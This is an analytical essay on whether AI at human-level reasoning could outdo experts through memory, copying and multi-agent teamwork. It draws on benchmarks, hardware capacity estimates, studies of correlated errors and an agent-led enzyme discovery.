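The largest gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window. A gain of that size would raise an agent that scored 40 out of 100 without memory to about 55. Most purpose-built memory systems did worse than keeping the full history. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its plain history, at about $18 a run, but only 8.6% with a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, at about $63 a run. Agents often persisted in early mistakes or relied on outdated beliefs.

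In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 related tasks in each of five fields, with feedback and a chance to write or revise skills after each task. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, agents did better when they worked through the tasks in order than when they started afresh on each one. The gains were modest, averaging about 0.10 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fields where the researchers tested this, agents that wrote skills did no better on average than agents that kept the earlier tasks and feedback in view.

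*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found that a stored lesson from one family of programming tasks could make an agent worse at another. An agent that kept separate lessons for each family scored 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory and 0.063 higher than one that applied all its lessons everywhere, so the agent that used every lesson did slightly worse than the one that never updated.

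The later assignments in *Continual Learning Exam* build on the earlier ones. Opus 5 completed all five in only 28 of the 120 tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt at each assignment. One failed assignment ends the task, so this low total doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 5 failed to retain what it had learned. Among the tasks that reached each stage, it passed 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%, which isn't a steady decline. But the tasks that reached later stages were probably easier, which could hide a decline. The benchmark also didn't include a run with the agent's memory reset, so we can't tell how much memory helped.

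The main results of these benchmarks cover only AI systems, so they don't show how people would compare. But a person usually gets much better at a job over the first few months, and an agent that achieves a quarter of the available improvement may not keep up. On work that takes months to learn, weak retention casts doubt on the parity premise, and memory of experience could be a human advantage.

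### Joining findings from different fields

The best argument that memory alone is a sufficient advantage is that it allows breadth. A hundred fields form 4,950 pairs, and a scientist who knows two fields well covers one pair. A mind that knew all hundred might notice a connection between any two, whereas specialists would first have to find each other and explain their work.

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found a valuable connection of this kind. One set of medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, which causes painfully cold fingers, to unusually thick blood. A separate set reported that fish oil makes blood less thick. Nobody had put the two together. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped patients with the primary form of the condition.

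The example partly counts against the argument, because Swanson was one person using ordinary literature searches. But it also supports the argument by showing that a useful discovery may need only two links, far fewer than in the chains on which the models failed in Tran and Saparov's test.

Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that do something similar, in which groups of agents propose and compare new uses for existing drugs. A good proposal has to connect knowledge about a drug with knowledge about a disease. But these systems also rely on many agents and on people to choose the research goal, so their results can't be credited to memory alone.

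Models that have absorbed so much of the scientific literature haven't yet produced large numbers of such discoveries, partly because knowing two facts is different from thinking of them together. Ten million findings form about 50 trillion pairs, almost all of them useless. Tran and Saparov told the models which two papers to connect, but a discoverer has to find them. An AI working at a person's pace could examine only a tiny fraction of the pairs, so it would need good judgement about where to look. At parity it has a capable human's judgement, which it can apply to every field it knows. That should produce more discoveries than one specialist makes, but there is no good estimate of how many more.

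Genewein and colleagues also discuss co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis of an "abstraction barrier", which holds that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but may be unable to form new ones. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton onward. This model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity without the concepts of calculus or universal gravitation. No individual person with the same education would have managed it either, so the example doesn't show that AI falls below a capable human.

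The disjunctive argument can still hold even if the barrier is real. Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that AI's superiority "results solely from superhuman speed and memory". Someone who accepts that has good reason to doubt that AI will produce the next theory of gravity. But Swanson's discovery needed no new concept, so the barrier would not prevent AI from finding more like it.

### Whether a narrow channel helps people think

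The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that people benefit from being able to communicate so little. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defines an "embodiment factor":

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

He takes about 10¹⁸ operations a second as a rough figure for simulating a brain and about 100 bits a second for human communication, which gives a ratio of 10¹⁶ operations per bit. A desktop computer that does 10¹⁰ operations a second and sends 10⁹ bits a second has a ratio of about 10. The inputs are rough, but errors of a factor of a thousand wouldn't close the gap.

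Since people can share only a tiny part of what they think, each needs a good internal model of the world and of other people. Lawrence gives the example of a man who comes home to find his partner, whose mother has been seriously ill, sitting in silence. He goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises that he knows why she is silent. The sound carries almost no information, but it is enough because the couple understand each other well.

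By Lawrence's argument, a machine with a wide channel is under less pressure to abstract. An AI that can reread its whole history, for example, has less need to work out the general rule behind it. The experiments on learning from experience fit this, since plain history generally worked at least as well as written lessons. Guan and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, the weakest model they tested, accumulated more skills but reused them less often. A simpler explanation is that models aren't yet good at writing notes.

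The main reply is that models train on human writing, which already contains the abstractions that people had to develop. Genewein and colleagues think this works at least to some degree, but they are unsure whether it is enough. Training also forces a model to compress, because its weights are far smaller than the text it learns from. Limited bandwidth doesn't guarantee humanlike abstraction, however. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) says that human language has to compress experience, but reports that artificial agents with limited bandwidth typically developed languages that lacked compositionality, the building of meanings from reusable parts. Those agents were much simpler than today's models.

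Parity already includes the ability to form the abstractions the AI's work requires, so Lawrence's argument is mainly a reason to doubt parity. It would count against the value of memory only if more information made the AI reason worse. Long texts do have that effect on current models, but an agent can limit the damage by loading only the documents it needs.

### People with libraries and search engines

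A person with a search engine can find most published facts within minutes if she knows what to look for. Memory is still an advantage when she has no reason to look. A battery engineer might never search the literature on textile dyes, even if it contained the compound she needed. Memory also helps when the answer depends on details scattered through a very long text, because a person may forget the beginning by the time she reaches the end. But if she can consult an AI model, she gains much of its breadth.

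Suppose the researcher in the corrosion project spends 60 of her 219 days of thinking and writing on the existing literature. An AI that already knew that literature would finish in 305 days instead of 365, which is 1.2 times as fast. If it also remembered an old study that halved the soaking time, it would need 232 days, or 1.6 times as fast. Memory would usually save a little time, but occasionally the AI would remember that someone had already tested the same coating, and it could skip the whole year-long project.

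Even the smallest of these gains is enough for an AI to finish before a single expert, but none of the usual ones comes close to ten times the output of a ten-person team. One AI might match the range of expertise in a firm of 5,000 people, but at a person's pace it would supply only about four people's working hours, even if it never stopped. An AI whose only advantage is memory could beat the firm only when the outcome depends on one connection that none of the 5,000 would think to look for.

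## How much copying alone is worth

An owner who can copy an AI isn't limited to the working hours of one instance. To isolate the value of copying, suppose the AI thinks at a person's pace and knows no more than a capable specialist. Suppose also that its copies never work together, since splitting a job among them is group work, which is a separate source of advantage. The AI then differs from a human specialist only in that its owner can start another copy whenever there is a computer to run it on.

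### What gets copied

A language model's skill is in its weights, which can be copied as a file. The file for Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, takes up 1.4 terabytes, according to aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from a benchmarking project at the research centre imec. A ten-gigabit connection could transfer it in about 19 minutes. Often no transfer is needed, because many instances can share one set of weights on the same machine, with separate memory only for the text each is working on. In aistack's test, one machine with eight GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) ran 16 instances of Kimi K3 at once. The machine had 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, which left at most 0.9 terabytes for the instances to share after the weights were loaded.

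The owner can also copy an instance's memory state. Genewein and colleagues compare this state to a lifetime of experience, and the code to DNA. If one instance has spent a month learning how a company keeps its accounts, the owner can start fifty more from that point, and none has to repeat the month. The owner can also halt them when there is no work and resume them later. Fifty new human accountants would each need a month to learn the system, and would expect to be paid even when there was no work.

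An AI company can train a model once and run many copies of it, whereas society has to spend time and money raising and training each additional worker. Sotala cites an estimate that raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and notes that two or even three decades can pass before a person does productive work. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and running an instance costs $10,000 a year. Running one instance for a year would cost just over $1 billion in total, but running a million would cost $11,000 each, including $1,000 for training. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* points out that a company can therefore justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person.

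Epoch AI goes further and argues that AI has increasing returns to scale. In its model, output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is the computing power used to run the AI, T is the computing power used to train it, and c is probably around 1. With c = 1, a company that doubles both gets four times the output. Running twice as many copies accounts for only one of these two doublings, and the other comes from training a better AI. The model also assumes that twice as many copies always do twice as much useful work, which is true of some kinds of work and badly wrong for others.

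### How many copies the hardware can run

The basic estimate is a division:

number of instances = total computing capacity / capacity that one instance uses

aistack's test gives the second quantity for one machine. Eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs ran 24 simultaneous coding sessions of the model GLM-5.2, or three per GPU. A company with 2,000 such machines could therefore run 48,000 instances. With 16 sessions open, the machine produced 170 tokens a second, which is about 480 words a minute for each session and close to the rate in Sumner's rewrite of Bun.

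How much work a group of instances can do depends on their speed as well as their number. Kimi K3 took a median of 38 minutes per task and GLM-5.2 took 26. According to aistack, Kimi K3 was about eight times slower than Anthropic's commercial coding service, which implies that the service took about five minutes. Running more sessions on the same hardware generally slows each one, so an owner can choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones.

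*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents the world could run at once, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. The estimate starts from projected shipments, from 2025 to 2027, of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits the production of AI chips. Li and Bye work out how many top-end GPUs this memory could supply and multiply by the number of agents each GPU can run. The result, as Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports, is 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents using the most capable models. Working around the clock, they would supply as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For the cheaper model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same method gives about 1.9 billion agents.

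These figures are upper limits in one respect, because companies also need chips for training and experiments. If a fifth of the hardware ran agents, the range for the best models would be about 7 to 34 million. No single company would control all of these agents. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

An hour of an agent's time may also be worth more or less than an hour of a person's. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and converted tokens into workdays in two ways, with very different results. The first was based on the speed at which people think, around 380 words a minute or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. The second was based on software tasks that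 take a person an hour, for which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. A workday then takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

The second conversion is better for judging what copies are worth because it counts the tokens needed to finish the work, not just those needed to produce text at a human rate. Combining the two conversions, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's would have given only about 100,000.

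### How fast the number grows

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms together cut the computing cost of running an AI of fixed ability by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten.

Prices have fallen faster than that. Genewein and colleagues cite one study in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and another, by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, in which it fell by a factor of 13 a year on average. Some of this decline comes from competition between sellers, who can't cut prices indefinitely. But even at the fourfold rate, a budget that pays for 1,000 instances today would pay for about a million in five years. At the thirteenfold rate, it would do so in less than three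 years.

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock of hardware has also grown, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold on a comparable measure. Each unit of raw power could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

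Genewein and colleagues list several reasons why the number of useful copies might grow more slowly. More advanced models may need much more computing power, and a large share of valuable work may require them, especially in contests such as cyber-defence where both sides keep upgrading. Companies may also use the extra capacity for AI research or simulations. The need for more advanced models is less of a problem for the disjunctive argument, because it requires only a fixed level of ability, which has been getting cheaper.

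### A thousand separate jobs

The simplest use of copies is to give each one its own job. Amodei, for example, writes that millions of copies could act independently on unrelated tasks. In the corrosion project, 1,000 instances could test 1,000 coatings in a year if the laboratory had 1,000 sets of tanks and enough technicians, but none of the papers would be finished any sooner. With only ten sets of tanks, each occupied for 146 days per study, the laboratory could finish about 25 studies a year, and nearly all of the copies would be idle.

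When the work is all thinking, each additional copy adds as much work as the first. The next table shows how many copies it takes to match the human hours at each bar, assuming each copy works around the clock at a person's pace.

| Bar | Instances needed | Machines needed at 24 instances each |
|---|---|---|
| Keep up with a single expert | 1 | 1 |
| Ten times the output of a ten-person team | 24 | 1 |
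| Match the hours of a firm of 5,000 people | 1,200 | 50 |
| Match in one year what 20,000 experts put in over ten | 48,000 | 2,000 |

An AI with only a speed advantage would need the same multiples, but no AI thinks anywhere near 48,000 times faster than a person. Running 48,000 instances takes 16,000 GPUs, and Epoch AI notes that companies commonly train a single frontier model on tens of thousands of GPUs. The lower worldwide estimate for 2027 is 33 million agents, almost 700 times the 48,000 needed to meet the highest bar.

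The table favors AI in some ways. Each instance in the Bun rewrite did only about 1.6 times as much per calendar day as an engineer would, rather than the 4.2 times its longer hours would suggest. At that rate, the last row needs 125,000 instances and about 5,200 machines. GLM-5.2 is also well short of parity on hard physics, and a model that reached it might need more hardware per instance. These corrections don't change the conclusion about quantity, because even a tenfold error would leave plenty of capacity.

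Both of the higher bars require more than quantity, though. A firm needs lawyers, accountants and salespeople as well as chemists, so 1,200 copies of one excellent corrosion chemist would run it badly. Genewein and colleagues' 20,000 experts all work on a single problem, so an AI can't beat them by completing 48,000 unrelated jobs. Copying alone is clearly enough when the bar is a large number of separate, similar tasks. For example, a thousand calculations like those in *TheoPhysEval* would take one physicist several working years, and doing them with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $2,300.

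Each further copy is also worth less if it has less valuable work to do. Sotala reports the economist Robin Hanson's argument that owners would keep making copies until a copy's wage fell to the cost of its hardware. Li and Bye raise a similar doubt about the near future. If only 20% of the planned computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but on recent trends the leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than that, prices will have to fall or many agents will have nothing to do.

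### The billions of minds that already exist

The physicist David Deutsch doubted that more minds would change much. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, Luke Muehlhauser's collection of objections and replies, quotes Deutsch's remark in *The Beginning of Infinity* that there is no reason to single out AI, since "we already have billions of humans". This objection applies directly to copying, because if an AI reasons no better than a capable human, each copy adds the equivalent of one more capable human to a world that already has plenty.

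Muehlhauser replied that speed, copyability and goal coordination "alone are transformative", meaning even without any better reasoning. He named the three advantages together, so his reply doesn't establish that copying would be enough on its own.

The numbers partly support Deutsch. About 3.5 billion people work, so even 700 million more full-time workers would enlarge the workforce by only a fifth, and 140 million would enlarge it by 4%. An increase of that size could be very disruptive for the people whose jobs it affected, but the added workers wouldn't outperform humanity as a whole.

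His objection is weaker against the rate of growth. The world's population grows by about 1% a year. If the capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would increase about 21-fold in two years, from the hours of 140 million workers to those of nearly 3 billion. Limits on memory chips and energy make it doubtful that this growth can continue for long, but the human population has never grown nearly as fast.

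Copying also lets the owner choose which mind to multiply. Of the billions of people alive, only a handful could have done the black-hole calculation in *TheoPhysEval* within a few days, and training more would take a decade. If one AI instance can do it, the owner can make a thousand copies of it. Copying is therefore most valuable where a shortage of a particular skill holds back the work. Deutsch's objection succeeds if AI has to surpass humanity as a whole, at least for the number of copies expected by 2027, but it gives little reason to think that AI couldn't surpass a specialist firm or research group.

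### Many attempts at one problem

An owner can also set every copy to work on the same problem and keep the best answer. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. So:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01 and k = 300, this comes to about 95%, so an AI that fails 99% of the time would still be very likely to succeed at least once in 300 attempts. The attempts can all run at the same time, and at GPT-6 Astra's average cost per problem in *TheoPhysEval*, they would cost about $700 in total. Copies of a language model make different attempts because the software normally chooses each token with some randomness, and a different word early on can lead to a different approach.

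In 2024 researchers studied how far this goes. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, and found that a simple curve fits it well:

log(coverage) ≈ a × k^b

Here a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the problems. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems on its first attempt and b is −0.3. Its coverage rises to about 45% with 10 attempts, 67% with 100 and 82% with 1,000. More attempts keep helping, but far less than the basic formula predicts. If every problem had a 20% chance of being solved on every attempt, 10 attempts would solve 89% of them.

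Within one family of models, the curves also had a similar shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale. This implies that a smaller model needs a fairly constant multiple of a larger model's attempts to match its results. If the smaller model needs ten attempts to match the larger one's first, it needs about 1,000 to match the larger one's first 100. Copies of a weaker AI can therefore sometimes replace a better one, though they need more attempts.

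*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) offers two explanations for curves like these: the problems may vary in difficulty, or the attempts may not be independent. Varying difficulty alone can make the basic formula badly misleading. Suppose the chance of success per attempt is 1% on half the problems and zero on the rest. Using the average of 0.5%, the formula predicts that 300 attempts per problem would solve 78% of the problems, but they would solve about 48%. Even a million attempts could never solve more than half, because extra copies, like extra speed, don't help an AI that lacks the necessary idea.

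Even when one copy finds the right answer, someone has to pick it out. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of incorrect ones. With p = 0.01, about three right answers and three wrong ones pass out of 300 attempts, so choosing among them gives a 50% chance of being right. With 300,000 attempts, the chance is still 50%, because about 3,000 of each pass. Improving it requires a better checker. Voting doesn't help either, because a right answer that only 1% of copies reach will lose to any wrong answer that 2% reach.

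*Best-of-Majority* (2025) studies this selection problem directly. A system generates many answers but may submit only k, and it succeeds if at least one of those is correct. The paper allows for error in the "reward model", a program that scores the answers, and calls an accurate reward model crucial in practice. It also examines whether a selection method keeps working as the number of generated answers grows. It may not, because a larger set contains more wrong answers that happen to score well.

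Lean is a nearly perfect checker of mathematical proofs once someone has stated the theorem correctly. A thousand attempts at a formal proof are therefore worth much more than a thousand attempts at a business plan. Software with good tests is in between, as the 19 faults that got through Bun's tests show. When a problem has a reliable checker and each attempt has a small but real chance of success, copying alone can be enough to outperform a single expert or a small team. It is less of an advantage over a large group, because 20,000 experts also make 20,000 attempts, and their ideas are more varied.

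### When copies make the same mistakes

Many questions have no checker, and the natural approach is to average several judgements. Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one forecaster says a bridge will cost $90 million, another says $110 million and the true cost is $100 million, their average is exactly right. But if both forgot to include the foundations, averaging leaves that mistake in place.

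The correlation r measures how far errors go together, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. If each judgement has an error of variance s², the average of n independent judgements has variance s²/n. When every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Comparing the two gives the number of independent judgements that n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

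For 1,000 copies with r = 0.1, the effective number is about 10. It cannot exceed 1/r, so a million copies would also be worth about 10.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 3 judgements are worth | 1,000 are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last row is based on measurements in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made almost no difference. The paper cites earlier research in which the correlation between people's errors was usually 0.1 to 0.3. It describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise", which fits the formula's result that asking all three is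 worth about 1.2 independent forecasts.

The figure probably overstates how much the models share actual mistakes. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 60% chance and it happens, both are off by 40 points, so their errors match although neither made a mistake. This affects the human range too, but that range comes from other studies and possibly from different kinds of question, so the comparison is rough. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

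However, other evidence suggests that better models won't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models that erred at random would agree a third of the time. Models shared substantially more errors if they were individually accurate, came from the same developer or used the same underlying architecture. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth, and good models may prefer those, so not all of the agreement is a sign of a common flaw. But copies of one model have the same developer, architecture and weights, so they are likely to make the same errors.

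Mixing models from different developers should therefore help, though the three forecasting models came from different developers and still had highly correlated errors. There is much less evidence on whether varied prompts or tools make copies of a single model more independent. An owner can tell one copy to look for a proof and another to look for a counterexample, or give each a different set of documents. That changes what they try and what they know, but it doesn't remove a misconception they all acquired in training. A tool that tests the answer is more promising, because it can catch an error that every copy makes. Reducing the correlation is worthwhile in any case, since going from 0.77 to 0.3 would raise the limit from 1.3 to 3.3, while adding a million more copies at 0.77 would leave it at 1.3.

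Copying alone gives an AI little advantage on judgements that can't be checked. If a person and an AI are equally accurate, five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.8 independent judges, while a million copies of the AI whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are worth 1.3.

Shared errors also affect copies that work on separate jobs, even though nobody averages their results. Suppose 1,000 engineers each design a bridge, and each has an independent 1% chance of overlooking a certain flaw. About ten of the bridges will have it. If 1,000 copies of an AI designed the bridges instead, each with the same 1% chance but with perfectly correlated errors, the expected number of flawed bridges would still be ten, but there would be a 99% chance that none had the flaw and a 1% chance that all 1,000 did.

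## How much working in large groups adds

A thousand copies can test a thousand coatings without coordinating, but they have to coordinate to design one aircraft, because a change to the wings affects the fuel tanks, and heavier tanks need stronger landing gear.

To keep the value of group work separate from that of copying, suppose an AI group has exactly as many members as the human team it competes with. Each member reasons as well as a human member, works at the same pace for the same hours, and remembers no more. The AI group can then get ahead only by wasting less effort on meetings, misunderstandings, rivalry and duplicated work. If the human team wastes a share w of its effort and the AI group wastes none, then:

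gain = 1 / (1 − w)

A perfectly coordinated AI group does 1.5 times as much work as a team of the same size that wastes a third of its effort. It would do ten times as much only if the team wasted 90%. On the corrosion project, ten perfectly coordinated instances would finish the 219 days of thinking and writing in 22 days and the whole project in 168. Ten people who wasted a third of their effort would need 179 days for the project, so perfect coordination would save only 11 days. The advantage over a large organisation could be much greater, if large organisations waste most of what their members could do.

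### Why large human groups cooperate badly

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson gave a well-known reason to expect a lot of waste, which Sotala uses to explain what digital minds might gain. Suppose a new law would be worth $10,000 to each of 1,000 small firms, and lobbying for it would cost $1 million. Together the firms would gain $10 million, ten times the cost. But one firm's $1,000 share hardly affects the outcome, and the firm benefits from the law whether or not it pays. Each firm therefore does best by leaving the cost to the others, and the campaign may never happen. If one firm made up a fifth of the industry, it would gain $2 million and could profitably pay for the whole campaign itself. This is why small groups, and groups with one dominant member, often do better than large groups of equals.

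Companies deal with this problem through salaries, contracts and supervision, all of which cost money. Sotala suggested that people might build minds with no self-interest, particularly if many copies existed and losing one hardly mattered. Such minds wouldn't need managers to stop them from shirking.

Copies of today's models come fairly close to sharing a goal, since they don't compete for pay or promotion. But members of a group can share a goal without knowing what the others are doing. In the Bun rewrite, Claude instances interfered with each other's unsaved work even though they had no conflict of interest. Copies can also have conflicting aims if their owner tells one to cut costs and another to improve quality.

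Sotala expected digital minds to communicate better too. People often misunderstand each other because they attach different concepts to the same words, which should happen less between copies of one mind. Digital minds could also exchange far more information at once. Current agents mostly send each other text, which they read much faster than people do, but they can still receive too much of it. If 20 agents each sent a coordinator a full record of 100,000 tokens, the coordinator would have two million tokens to read, twice what fits in a million-token context window. The agents have to send summaries instead, and a summary may omit a detail that another agent needs.

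The last gain on Sotala's list is transferring skills without teaching. A mind that had mastered a skill could pass it to all the others as a self-contained module. Agents already do something like this when they share written procedures, though the procedures have helped only modestly so far.

### Where a team of agents loses information

In a common design, one agent acts as coordinator. It splits the job, gives each part to a worker, merges the workers' reports and sends out further tasks if something is missing, and any of these steps can go wrong.

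Splitting a job does harm if its parts can't be separated. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give the example of making a stone wall in Minecraft. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall, in three turns. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

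A single agent keeps its whole history in one place, but agents in a team have to condense theirs into messages, which leave out some of the context. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents' understanding of their situation overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

Merging true reports can produce a false result. If one worker finds a company's revenue for the calendar year and another finds its costs for a financial year that ends in March, subtracting the costs from the revenue gives the wrong profit.

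A coordinator that compares the reports may catch such an error. Kim and colleagues estimate that failures between agents multiplied errors 17.2 times when nobody checked the workers' output and 4.4 times when a coordinator did. These figures come from an analysis of the agents' working records. The effect on task failures was much smaller, with teams failing at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. A checker that is a copy of the worker tends to make the same mistakes, so it may approve an error that a different model would catch.

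### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Many comparisons give the team more computing power than the single agent, so a better score may only reflect the extra computing power. Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT tried to rule this out. They gave every system the same tools, instructions and maximum total number of reasoning rounds, so each team member got fewer rounds than an agent working alone. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and team design. The largest teams had about four agents.

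The table gives average success rates for three of the five designs. "Separate agents" worked without communicating, and a program then joined their answers.

| Work | Single agent | Separate agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on websites | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
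| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Teams of agents did much better than a single agent at financial analysis, even when the single agent had the same budget. To assess a merger, one agent can read the regulatory news while another studies the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. A single agent went through these sources one after another and covered too few of them. In crafting, every team design did much worse than a single agent, because each step depends on the one before. Averaged over all the teams and tasks, the difference from a single agent was −0.3%, so dividing a fixed budget among several agents brought no general benefit.

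The column for separate agents matters most for the disjunctive argument because it comes closest to copying without cooperation. Teams with a coordinator did better than separate agents on five of the six kinds of work. Across the six rows, separate agents succeeded about 38% of the time, coordinated teams 44% and single agents 45.5%. Cooperation therefore made up for most of what the agents lost by splitting the budget, but on average coordinated teams did no better than single agents. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of cooperation, because the program joined the separate agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote, which a sensible owner of many copies would do.

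Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. There were exceptions, such as a team that reached 66% on the office tasks by having its members debate. The overall pattern suggests that better models will need teams less for today's tasks, though owners will presumably give those models harder tasks, on which a single agent often fails.

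The results are weak evidence about large groups of the best current models. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The software-fixing and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination, so the small differences in those rows mean little. The study also measured success but not time, and a team that succeeds as often as a single agent may finish much sooner. An owner with idle hardware may not mind paying for the extra agents, though Amdahl's law limits how much time the team saves.

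Larger teams appear in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which reports experiments on building web applications. As the researchers added agents, the number of tokens each agent used fell at first, reached its lowest point at around eight agents and then rose. A simple model shows what this could mean. Suppose the job takes W tokens of actual work, and each agent spends d tokens on communicating with each of the others. In a group of n agents:

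tokens per agent = W/n + d(n − 1)

This is lowest when n² = W/d, where each agent uses about as many tokens on messages as on its share of the job. If the lowest point is at eight agents, the team would use nearly twice as many tokens as one agent. That could still be worthwhile if the job finishes several times sooner, but eight isn't necessarily the best team size.

The formula also shows why large groups need some structure. If everyone talks to everyone, 8 agents form 28 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500. A hierarchy avoids most of those conversations, as it does in human firms, but requires more summaries. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) also compares groups of agents to firms, which can gain efficiency as they grow and later lose it, and suggests weighing what each extra agent adds against the overhead it creates.

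### The search by 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a discovery by a much larger group. Anthropic's biologists were looking for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* explains why this is hard. Ordinary search programs find only the features that someone has specified. Human experts notice other oddities, but they can't read a database of that size.

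Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that a team gave Claude Mythos 5 a single research brief and left it to work for 21.5 hours. The search took 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens. In each task, one agent planned and did the work while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to the human scientists.

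One report described an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits next to a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, similar to those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that led to modern gene editing. An agent on a side investigation noticed the pattern "by eye" while reading the raw DNA. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them. Anthropic's scientists found in laboratory tests that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but the team didn't know what the system does and hadn't shown that the enzyme is active.

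The recognition happened in a single session. The other sessions mainly made it more likely that some agent would look in the right place, which is largely a benefit of having many copies. Cooperation may have helped through the reviews and the freedom to open new tasks, especially since the discovery came from a side path. But each session used only about 227,000 tokens on average, so one agent could have worked through them one after another on the same token budget, though it would have taken longer. Without a comparison to a single agent working this way, or to 949 sessions that shared nothing, we can't tell how much working as a group added.

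People also disputed whether the discovery was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had done research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the pattern and had discussed its unpublished work with Claude. He called the result "essentially the same finding", according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, as The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), describes the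 scientists' part as "only high-level direction".

Whether the agents beat a human team depends partly on this dispute. If Mestre is right about the pattern, a small group of specialists made the discovery first, although the agents may still have needed far less time. The Chinese news report *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) relays Anthropic's hope that such searches could reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours. It also quotes Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, who found the result an exciting example of agents contributing to biology.

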